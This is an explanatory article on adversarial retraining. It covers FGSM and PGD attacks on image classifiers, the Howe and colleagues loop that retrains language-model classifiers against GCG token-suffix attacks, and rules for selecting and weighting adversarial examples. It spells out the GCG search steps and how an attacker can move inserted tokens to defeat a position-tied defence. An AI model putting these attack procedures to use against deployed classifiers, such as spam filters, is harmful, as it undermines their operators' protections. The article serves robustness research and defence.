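# Choosing adversarial examples and perturbation budgets for repeated adversarial retraining

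## What adversarial retraining is and what it tries to improve

Adversarial retraining is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. In each cycle, developers attack a trained model, collect the inputs on which it fails, and train it further on those inputs with the correct answers attached. They then attack the retrained model to begin the next cycle. Most of the measured evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, but developers also use the method on text classifiers, language models and game-playing systems.

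An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. A photograph of a horse with a faint pattern laid over it still shows a horse, so a classifier that now answers "truck" has made an error. Researchers choose how faint the pattern must be as part of the threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. For images, the usual threat model lets the attacker inspect the network's internals and raise or lower every pixel value by at most epsilon (ε), the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 of the brightness range.

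Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial retraining aims to raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy too much.

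### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a classifier multiplies its two inputs by weights of 1.2 and −0.8, adds a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. A point's margin is the size of that total, made negative if the output is wrong. If three test points have margins of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05, all three are classified correctly and clean accuracy is 3/3.

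Suppose an attacker can move each input by up to ε. The most damaging attack moves each input by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. This lowers the margin by 1.2ε through one input and 0.8ε through the other, for a total of 2ε, because the absolute values of the weights sum to 2. At ε = 0.05 the margins fall by 0.1, to 0.4, 0.05 and −0.05, and robust accuracy is 2/3. At ε = 0.1 they fall by 0.2, to 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15, and robust accuracy is 1/3.

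Each point therefore breaks at a budget equal to half its margin, which gives 0.25, 0.075 and 0.025. Shrinking the weights does not help, because halving every weight and the constant also halves the margins, so the breaking points stay the same. Training has to find weights that give more points a large margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the same arithmetic to explain why changes too small to notice can do so much harm. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the total by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only ε, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values. With a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error rate of the paper's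 linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

### The objective, and two attacks that approximate it

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that search:

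$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the change the attacker makes, S for the set of changes the budget allows, and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses weights that minimize the average of those worst losses (the outer minimum). If the worst loss on an example is small, no allowed change can fool the model on that example, whatever method an attacker uses.

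In the linear case the inner maximum took one line of arithmetic. A deep network offers no such formula, so every practical attack is an approximation. The simplest is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

1. Feed the input to the model and compute the loss against the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel, that is, whether raising the pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
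3. Keep only the signs, and move every pixel by the full ε in its loss-raising direction.

On the linear classifier above, these steps produce exactly the best attack. In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, and a direction that raises the loss near the original image may stop doing so before the pixel has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the direction as it goes:

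1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step α in its loss-raising direction.
3. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 in either direction. The steps can therefore change a pixel's value by up to 14/255, nearly the full 16/255 width of the allowed range.

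PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss, and the case for using it is experimental. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found many peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attack relying only on gradients would not do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, since a better search might fool the model on some of the inputs it got right.

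### Perturbation budget and attack strength

The budget limits what the attacker may do. Attack strength is how thoroughly the attack searches within those limits, measured in steps, restarts, queries or computation. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 who changed only the input with weight 1.2 would lower the margins by 0.12, leaving 0.38, 0.03 and −0.07. Measured robust accuracy would be 2/3, although the true value at that budget is 1/3.

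Real networks show the same effect. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at a fixed budget of 8/255, had 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Even fifty-step PGD can miss many adversarial examples. For one training method at the same budget, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy against fifty-step PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks.

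Raising the budget is different because it changes what is being measured. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten-step PGD training is 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. A budget can also be too large for the task to make sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

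Current practice treats the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps as separate settings. The adversarial-training task in *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, has separate parameters for the budget, the step size and the number of PGD steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports clean accuracy beside results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, and other attacks, all at a budget of 8/255 unless it specifies otherwise. A developer comparing two retraining cycles also needs to keep the settings separate, because if robust accuracy drops after both the budget and the number of steps went up, either change could have caused the drop.

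Text has no natural equivalent of 8/255, because a word can't be changed by 3%. The budget is usually the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) that the attacker may replace or add to a prompt. Strength is then the number of search steps, queries to the model, or turns in a conversation. For an attack that may append 20 tokens, raising the number of queries from 500 to 5,000 increases its strength, while raising the limit to 40 tokens increases its budget. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 ways to fill 20 places, so no search can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

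Token counts are a rougher limit than pixel distances. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, while paraphrasing the entire input can leave it unchanged, so someone has to check separately that the correct answer still holds. Conversation turns are also hard to use as a limit, because each one gives the attacker feedback to search with and adds text to the input. If a threat model caps the number of turns, a test report should state the cap as part of what the attacker is allowed to do, along with the number of turns the attack actually used.

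### From single-step training to the current CIFAR-10 scale

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. This reduced a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out and rarely move an image in the direction that causes errors.

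Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that single-step training on the much larger ImageNet collection gave no real protection against multi-step attacks. A year later, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, a multi-step attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 87.3% clean accuracy and reached the 45.8% under attack already mentioned, which they called "still far from satisfactory". Single-step training has since improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for fast training of a small network. The only better result in its comparison comes from multi-step training, which takes several times as much computation.

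The best verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 74%. In April 2026, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy from its own AutoAttack evaluation, but the leaderboard does not include this result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) repeats a robust accuracy of 75.28% for a method named MeanSparse, but RobustBench records that a better-adapted attack lowered it to 73.10%.

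The training attack in these record models is still a familiar form of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255, and they estimate that this attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. But the amounts of data and total compute have grown. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

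The realistic ceiling on this scale is below 100%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and from the answers estimated human accuracy on AutoAttack images at around 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. By the definition above, those images are not adversarial examples, so a model's failure to give the original label is not an error.

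Making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench at this budget average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was 7.59 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. Over half of those comparisons use a related design, but the gap is similar, at 7.92 points, for the exact matches alone.

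### Two training loops with one name

Almost all the results so far come from a loop that makes new adversarial examples for every batch, the small set of inputs a network processes before each update to its weights. In the loop Kurakin and colleagues describe, each step reads 32 images, replaces 16 of them with adversarial versions computed against the current network, and updates the weights once. Each adversarial example is used for only one update, so over a run of about 150,000 updates, the attack is run against well over 100,000 successive versions of the network.

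Retraining in cycles works on a different timescale. Developers finish a model, attack it, add the adversarial examples to a stored pool of training data, update the model and test it. An example may stay in the pool for several cycles, and developers who run five cycles attack five versions of the model. This suits attacks that are too slow to run at every update, such as those that people write by hand. Papers often use the same words for retraining in cycles and for generating examples during training. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022), for instance, describes Mądry and colleagues' method as retraining on a dataset that includes PGD samples. That sounds like a stored pool, but the method computes new examples during training.

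The distinction matters because the min-max justification for training on attacked inputs depends on the current weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. Roughly, it implies that one can lower the worst-case loss by finding the worst input for the current weights and training on it as if it were ordinary data. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in their experiments. A stored example produced a high loss under an earlier set of weights. Once the weights change, the loss on that example cannot exceed the worst loss within the budget and may be much lower.

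Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples computed on a copy trained only on natural images, which is roughly the position of a first-cycle pool after retraining. The robust network classified 86.0% of them correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%. On examples that the same seven-step attack computed on the robust network itself, accuracy was 50.0%, or 36 percentage points lower. A team that tested only on its stored examples would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

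Older adversarial examples can be harder for a retrained model than fresh ones. After adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the original model and 17.9% of those made on the new model. Both sets came from FGSM, which may have been too weak to find the new model's worst-case examples.

Findings about attacking a fixed network apply directly to retraining cycles, because the computation is the same in both loops. These include how FGSM and PGD work, the effect of extra steps, and the difference between an attack's budget and its strength. Findings about what a network can represent probably apply as well. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks trained against PGD assign every image to one class, and storing the examples would not make such a network larger.

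Advice that assumes a constant supply of fresh examples is less safe to apply to retraining in cycles. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image would get a new random start the next time it was used. If a cycle attacks each image once and stores the result, the image gets no new start until the next cycle, so extra restarts may well be worth the computation. The same doubt applies to the proportion of adversarial examples in the training data and the length of training, because researchers tuned both with examples that changed at every update. Before relying on such a setting in cycles, a developer has to retrain with it and with an alternative, then run new attacks on both models at the same budget and strength.

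## A complete retraining loop with numbers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes a retraining loop for text classifiers and gives the settings used. The researchers kept a pool of attacked examples and attacked the current model afresh in every round. Their earlier *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler loop. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the 2025 paper, reports some findings that changed in the final version.

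### The classifiers and the attack

Howe and colleagues built the classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the Qwen2.5 models have 0.5 to 7 billion. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained each model on 20,000 clean examples of a task. In the Spam task, the model decides whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In Helpful and Harmless, it picks the better of two chatbot conversations. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether two strings are the same, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer.

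The attacker may append ten tokens to the end of the prompt. In one attacked PasswordMatch prompt, the system password is "spinodal", the user enters "distraught", and a string of nonsense follows. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything after the user's password, so the model should still deny access. WordLength has a similar instruction. In the other tasks, the added tokens could change the correct answer, so the researchers checked a random sample of attacked inputs by hand to confirm that the labels were still correct.

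The main attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which needs access to the model's internals. Like PGD, it uses the gradient of the loss, but it can't move a token by a small amount, so it swaps whole tokens:

1. Fill the ten places with arbitrary tokens.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would push the model hardest towards the wrong label, and shortlist 256 for each place.
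3. Build 128 candidate strings, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one, and run the model on all of them.
4. Keep the best candidate and go back to step 2.

A 50-step attack on one input therefore tests 6,400 candidate strings. For comparison, the researchers used RandomToken, which fills all ten places at random, tests the result, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. It uses no gradients, and each try takes much less computation than a GCG step.

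### One round

The loop starts with a classifier trained only on clean data and an empty pool. Each round has four steps:

1. Attack the current model on 200 examples from the clean training set.
2. Add the 200 attacked examples to the pool with their correct labels.
3. Draw 1,000 training examples, taking as many as possible from the pool up to a maximum of 800, and the rest from the clean set.
4. Train the model on them and save a checkpoint, a copy of its weights for later testing.

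Models with about a billion parameters go through eight rounds. The number of attack steps rises in a straight line according to

$$k = 8 + \frac{r}{R}\,(64 - 8)$$

where r is the current round and R the total number of rounds. For an eight-round run, the settings work out as follows:

| Round | Examples in pool | Drawn from pool | Drawn from clean set | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 15 |
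| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 22 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 43 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 800 | 200 | 50 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 | 64 |

In round 6, for example, the attack runs for 8 + 0.75 × 56 = 50 steps on each of 200 inputs. The pool grows from 1,000 to 1,200 examples, and the model trains on 800 of them and 200 clean examples. The first attack runs for 15 steps, not the 8 that the formula starts from, because the rounds are numbered from 1.

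The search takes most of the work in a round. Round 6 tests up to 1.28 million candidate strings to produce 200 new examples, and then trains on 1,000. Each test takes little computation because the model can reuse what it computed for the part of the prompt before the ten tokens, but the number of tests grows with every round.

The training set, by contrast, stays the same size. In their simpler 2024 loop, Howe and colleagues started with 2,000 clean examples, added 200 attacked ones each round, and trained on everything so far. They mixed the two kinds to keep performance on clean inputs while lowering the attack success rate. But each round of that design takes more computation than the one before. With batches of eight examples, round 1 takes 275 batches and round 8 takes 450. The share of attacked examples also rises, from 9% in the first round to 50% in the tenth and 75% in the thirtieth.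 Drawing a fixed 1,000 examples each round keeps the training computation constant for a given model, and capping attacked examples at 800 keeps at least a fifth of the training set clean. An appendix to the final paper still describes the number of training examples as growing each round, which fits the older design and could mislead anyone repeating the work.

The pool grows by exactly 200 no matter how often the attack succeeds, so it appears to include attacked inputs that the model still classified correctly, which are not strictly adversarial examples. These inputs could make up a large part of each new batch in late rounds, though the rule for drawing from the pool makes them less likely to reach the training set.

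### Drawing from the pool

Until round 4 the pool holds no more than 800 examples, and the model trains on all of them. After that Howe and colleagues draw at random, with weights that favour examples that are recent and on which the model has a high loss. They rank the whole pool twice, from oldest to newest and from lowest loss to highest, and average the two ranks. An example with average rank r then gets the weight

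$$w = e^{0.005\,r}$$

The weight doubles whenever the average rank rises by ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139. An example that moves up in only one of the two rankings must therefore rise about 277 places to double its weight.

Four made-up examples from the 1,200 in round 6 show how recency and loss trade off:

| Example | Recency rank | Loss rank | Average rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, high loss | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,125 | 277 |
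| New, low loss | 1,100 | 150 | 625 | 22.8 |
| Old, high loss | 100 | 1,150 | 625 | 22.8 |
| Old, low loss | 100 | 150 | 125 | 1.9 |

An old example that is still hard for the model has the same weight as a new one that is already easy. In a single draw, each is about 12 times as likely to be picked as an old, easy example, and a new, hard example is about 12 times as likely to be picked as either of them.

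These weights matter much more if the same example can be drawn more than once. Without repeats, drawing 800 of 1,200 examples uses two thirds of the pool whatever the weights are, and the weights mainly affect which 400 are left out. With repeats, and if the two rankings are unrelated, the new, hard example would fill between four and five of the 800 places on average, while the old, easy one would appear about once in 30 draws of 800. A developer copying the rule therefore needs to settle whether repeats are allowed.

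The rule also becomes more selective as the pool grows, because the 0.005 applies to ranks and not to proportions of the pool. Every round adds 200 new examples, so an example one round older than another is 200 places lower in recency and 100 lower on average. If their loss ranks are equal, the older example's weight is smaller by a factor of 1.65. Over seven rounds of age, the factor is about 33. The smallest Pythia model runs for 60 rounds and ends with a pool of 12,000, where a 50-round difference in age gives a factor of about 70 billion. An example that old stays in storage but has practically no chance of selection unless its loss rank is far higher than that of newer ones. The largest model runs for only five rounds and uses the rule once, to choose 800 of 1,000 examples. The same formula and constant therefore produce quite different policies for short and long runs. To get the same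 policy in both, a developer could divide each rank by the size of the pool before applying the weight.

### Raising the number of attack steps

Howe and colleagues lengthen the attack because, after several rounds, an attack of constant strength hardly ever succeeds against the model. Further rounds at that strength would add mostly inputs that the model already classifies correctly, and training on those teaches it little.

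This schedule keeps the perturbation budget at ten tokens in every round but strengthens the attack. The number of candidate strings the attack tests on each input rises from 1,920 at 15 steps to 8,192 at 64 steps.

The schedule spreads the increase in attack steps over however many rounds a model gets, which complicates comparisons between models. To use similar amounts of compute on each size, the researchers gave the largest Pythia model five rounds and the smallest 60. After five rounds, the largest has trained against the full 64-step attacks, while the smallest has reached only about 13 steps. When the final paper reports that larger models need fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, part of the difference could come from their stronger training attacks. In the simpler 2024 loop, Howe and colleagues used a ten-step attack for every size and still found that larger models improved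 in fewer rounds, which suggests that attack strength doesn't explain the whole difference. However, larger models use more compute per round, and in the final paper they needed more total compute than smaller ones to become equally robust.

### How far robustness improved

Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. They measured this on inputs kept out of training, with a 128-step attack, twice as long as the longest used in training. In the preprint, they report that adversarial training using less than 2% of the model's pretraining compute reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 95% to 2%. Using a larger model lowered the success rate less for the same amount of compute. On IMDB, the task where size helped most, raising pretraining compute by 3,000% lowered the success rate from 99% to 15%.

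Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed level or improved, whereas image classifiers usually lose clean accuracy as they become robust. The form of the attack may explain the difference. Howe and colleagues (2024) suggest that larger models learn a general defence, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. A classifier can do that with little loss of accuracy on ordinary emails, which do not end in ten nonsense tokens. The changes to an attacked image are spread over the whole picture, so an image classifier can't ignore them in the same way. If the models learned this kind of defence, the low success rates are weaker evidence of robustness to attacks that put the tokens somewhere else or make them look natural.

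### Attacks that were not part of training

Howe and colleagues also tested whether robustness from GCG training carries over to BEAST, an attack that builds its string one token at a time and keeps only a few of the best partial strings at each stage. In their setup, BEAST adds 25 tokens, more than GCG, but searches much less thoroughly. Robustness carried over well for every model size, roughly in proportion to how robust the model had become against GCG. This suggests that the robustness can extend to a different search method and a longer string, but BEAST is the weaker attack, so the result gives no assurance about stronger ones.

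Moving the tokens made the models less robust. When GCG inserted its ten tokens 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Robustness also depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handled the moved tokens on Spam but not on Harmless, which is harder. When the tokens went at the very start of the prompt, no model size was reliably robust, though this result comes from a single random seed. A prefix attack takes a lot of compute because the model must recompute everything after the changed tokens.

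The pattern fits a defence tied partly to position. A suspicious string near the end still resembles the training examples, and a larger model can generalise from them to a string a little earlier in the text. A ten-token limit is therefore an incomplete threat model unless it also specifies where the tokens may go. Moving the same ten tokens to a new place is an easy way to test how narrow the defence is.

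Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. In the final paper, it lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from merely seeing unexpected strings at the end of a prompt, which adds little to what larger models already do. In 2024 they had reported that robustness carried over from random tokens to GCG only in the larger models, which they took as a sign that those models had learned the general idea of a suspicious ending. The earlier test used a ten-step GCG attack over ten rounds, while the final paper's test attacks ran much longer. This difference in test strength may explain the reversal, but it is still unclear which model sizes benefit from random tokens. In both versions, random tokens protected less well than training on GCG, even though the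 final training runs allowed between 1,024 and 2,048 random tries per input.

### What happens when both sides spend more compute

An attacker can respond to a more robust model by searching longer. To see whether extra compute favors the attacker or the defender, Howe and colleagues added up the compute spent on adversarial training up to each saved checkpoint, including the search for adversarial examples. They then attacked the checkpoint with GCG, found how many steps it took to succeed on 2% of inputs, and converted that number into compute per input. They interpolated between steps, so if the success rate was 1% after ten steps and 3% after eleven, the 2% point would be 10.5 steps.

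Plotted on logarithmic scales, the results lie near straight lines. If the slope of a line is s, then

$$\text{attack compute} \propto (\text{training compute})^{s}$$

and doubling the training compute multiplies the attacker's cost by 2^s. At a slope of 1 the attacker would also have to double. At a slope of 0.5, to pick a number for illustration, the attacker would need only 1.41 times as much compute as before. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size. So if both sides double their compute, the attacker comes out ahead, and the defender's position was worse still when the attacker used a new method or a new insertion point.

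The preprint's results were more favourable to the defender. Howe and colleagues used a 5% success rate as the threshold and found that attack and defence were roughly level on some tasks and model sizes. For the final paper they changed the threshold and tested more and larger models, so it is hard to say which change removed the parity.

A slope below 1 describes a trend within one model size. Howe and colleagues also compared sizes and found that larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. They suggest that, if this trend continues, attack will eventually take more compute than defence. In the published abstract, they write cautiously that larger adversarially trained models "might give defense the advantage in the long run". They extrapolated this from models of up to 11.6 billion parameters, whereas they measured the attackers' gain within each size.

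The comparison is also uneven, because training is done once and protects the model against every later attack, while the attacker's figure covers one input. An attacker who wants to get a thousand spam emails past a filter has to spend that compute many times over, but one who needs a single success can pick the easiest target. In absolute terms, Howe and colleagues found in the preprint that an attack took orders of magnitude less compute than the training meant to stop it.

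Both compute estimates also depend on GCG. If another search reaches 2% with less compute, the attacker needs less than the plot shows. A more efficient way of finding training examples would reduce the defender's compute, and the researchers mention searching in the model's internal representations, instead of over tokens, as a candidate. Their operation counts are approximations that assume two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass and four in a backward pass. These uncertainties affect the absolute amounts of compute more than the slopes, since an error that multiplies every amount by the same factor shifts a line without tilting it.

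### Which settings the study compared

Some parts of this loop have more evidence behind them than others. Howe and colleagues compared training attacks (GCG and RandomToken), model sizes, two model families and several tasks, and their saved checkpoints let them compare different numbers of rounds. In an early version, they also tried test sets of 2,000 and 200 examples, found that using the smaller set hardly affected the variance of the measured success rate, and later settled on 500.

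They adopted most of the numbers that define a round without reporting a comparison with alternatives. These include the 200 new examples, the 1,000 training examples, the cap of 800, the equal weighting of loss and recency, the constant 0.005, and the rise from 8 to 64 steps. They give sensible reasons for some of these, but the good results are for the whole combination and don't show how much each choice contributed. Comparing the final loop with the 2024 loop doesn't show this either, because the two differed in training set size, proportion of clean examples, sampling and attack schedule all at once.

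A developer could easily test the rising attack schedule and the sampling rule separately. In an eight-round run, the attack lengths add up to 316 steps per input, an average of 39.5 per round. To test the schedule, the developer could run the same loop with a fixed 40-step attack, which uses nearly the same total number of steps, and then test both final models with a new 128-step attack. If the model trained on the rising schedule did better, the advantage would come from the order of the steps. To test the sampling rule, the developer would keep the schedule and draw the 800 pooled examples with equal weights. That comparison needs a run of well over eight rounds, because in a short run even equal-weight sampling draws at least half the pool every round.

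## Choosing which adversarial examples to train on

A retraining cycle usually includes a fixed number of adversarial examples. Howe and colleagues chose theirs using a rule that favoured recent examples with a high loss. The table compares five simpler rules. The decision boundary in the fourth row is the set of inputs where the model's answer switches from one class to another.

| Rule | Computation | Cost beyond the attack | What it leaves out |
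|---|---|---|---|
| Every generated example, or a random sample | None | None | Nothing, but many places go to inputs the model already handles |
| Successful attacks only | Is the model's answer wrong? | Almost none | Near misses that a longer attack would have broken |
| Highest loss | Loss on each attacked input | Sorting | Moderately hard examples |
| Nearest the decision boundary | Gap between the true class and its strongest rival | Sorting | Safe examples, and those the model gets badly wrong |
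| Spread over classes and input types | Class or cluster of each example | One run of the model per example, plus clustering | Some of the hardest examples in crowded clusters |

Selecting examples by the outcome of the attack requires attacking more inputs than will be used for training, and attacks usually take far more compute than sorting the results. To pick the hardest 100 of 1,000 attacked inputs, a developer has to run 1,000 attacks, ten times as many as without selection. Picking inputs before the attack, for example by the model's confidence on the clean versions, avoids the extra attacks but relies on a guess about which attacks will work. Picking from a stored pool of adversarial examples also takes little compute, because updating each example's loss requires only one run of the model.

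### Inputs the model already gets wrong

A "successful" attack is hard to define when the model already misclassifies some inputs. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) divides training examples into five groups according to how the model classifies them before and after the attack. An input that was classified correctly can stay correct or become misclassified. An input that was already misclassified can keep its wrong label, get a different wrong label or, by accident, get the right one. Strictly, only inputs that change from correctly classified to misclassified are adversarial examples, so a team that counts successes this way may drop every input that the model misclassified from the start.

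Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much misclassified training images contribute to robustness. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. When they retrained it with the misclassified 13% left unattacked, robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD dropped sharply. Leaving an equally large set of correctly classified images unattacked instead made only a slight difference.

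Attack strength, by contrast, mattered more for the correctly classified images. Using one-step FGSM on them tended to lower robust accuracy, while using it on the misclassified images hardly changed it. A developer could therefore keep the misclassified inputs in the cycle and attack them with a single step. If 13% of inputs get one attack step and the rest get ten, the cycle needs about 12% fewer attack steps.

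From these results Wang, Zou and colleagues built misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). For a clean input x, its attacked version x′ and the correct class y, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k. The first term is the ordinary loss on the attacked input, and the second grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output on the attacked input has moved from its output on the clean one. MART multiplies that measure by 1 − p_y(x), which is large when the model does badly on the clean input. At λ = 5, the multiplier is 0.5 for an image whose clean version gets a true-class probability of 0.9, and 4 for one that gets 0.2.

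MART keeps every example and weights it using the model's output on the clean input, which requires no extra attacks. A developer with a fixed quota of examples could instead select them by ranking inputs on 1 − p_y(x), but the published results don't test that version.

On ResNet-18, a standard small network, Wang, Zou and colleagues measured 55.57% robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD for MART and 47.55% for ordinary PGD training. Clean accuracy was 83.07% for MART and 84.44% for ordinary training. They did not report AutoAttack results, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) later did in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. In those runs, MART's robust accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than ordinary training's under 100-step PGD and 3.5 points higher under AutoAttack, so most of the gain remained under the stronger attack.

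*A3T* (2022) proposes nearly the opposite of MART's treatment of misclassified images. According to the paper, a model misclassifies an image because very close images of another class keep the model from fitting it. MART fills the space around such an image with new examples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one. A3T instead generates lower-loss examples around the image, which reduces the effect of misclassified images on the decision boundary.

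### Weighting examples by how quickly they break

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) puts the weight on images that an attack breaks quickly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. They estimate the distance by counting κ, the number of PGD steps for which the image keeps its correct answer, out of a maximum of K. The weight is

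$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

and they then scale the weights so that they add up to 1 within each batch. The constant λ shifts the curve, and a very large λ gives every example the same weight.

With ten steps and λ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies from the start gets a weight of almost 1. An image that lasts four steps gets 0.88, one that lasts six gets 0.12, and one that survives all ten gets 0.00005. This weighting is close to a selection rule, because images that survive the attack have practically no influence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use equal weights for the first 30 of 100 passes through the training data, because κ means little before the network has learned a sensible boundary.

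Counting steps adds almost no computation while PGD is running. For a stored pool it takes more computation, because κ was measured on an earlier model and the developer would have to attack every example again to update it.

In the first results, on a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's final model had 53.76% robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD, compared with 46.73% for ordinary PGD training. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

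### How GAIRAT's gains disappeared

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed the PGD attack only by multiplying the network's raw class scores by 10 before computing the loss. This changes the gradient that guides the attack but not the network's predictions, because the highest score stays the highest. The scaling lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. It made the attack weaker against an ordinary PGD-trained network, which had 52.61% robust accuracy under the scaled attack. When each network faced the version of the attack that lowered its accuracy more, GAIRAT's robust accuracy was about three points below that of ordinary training.

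Hitaj and colleagues attribute the original result to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack little useful direction even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. Adding steps does not fix this. A 200-step PGD attack with very small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a developer who tested it only with longer versions of the training attack would have missed the weakness.

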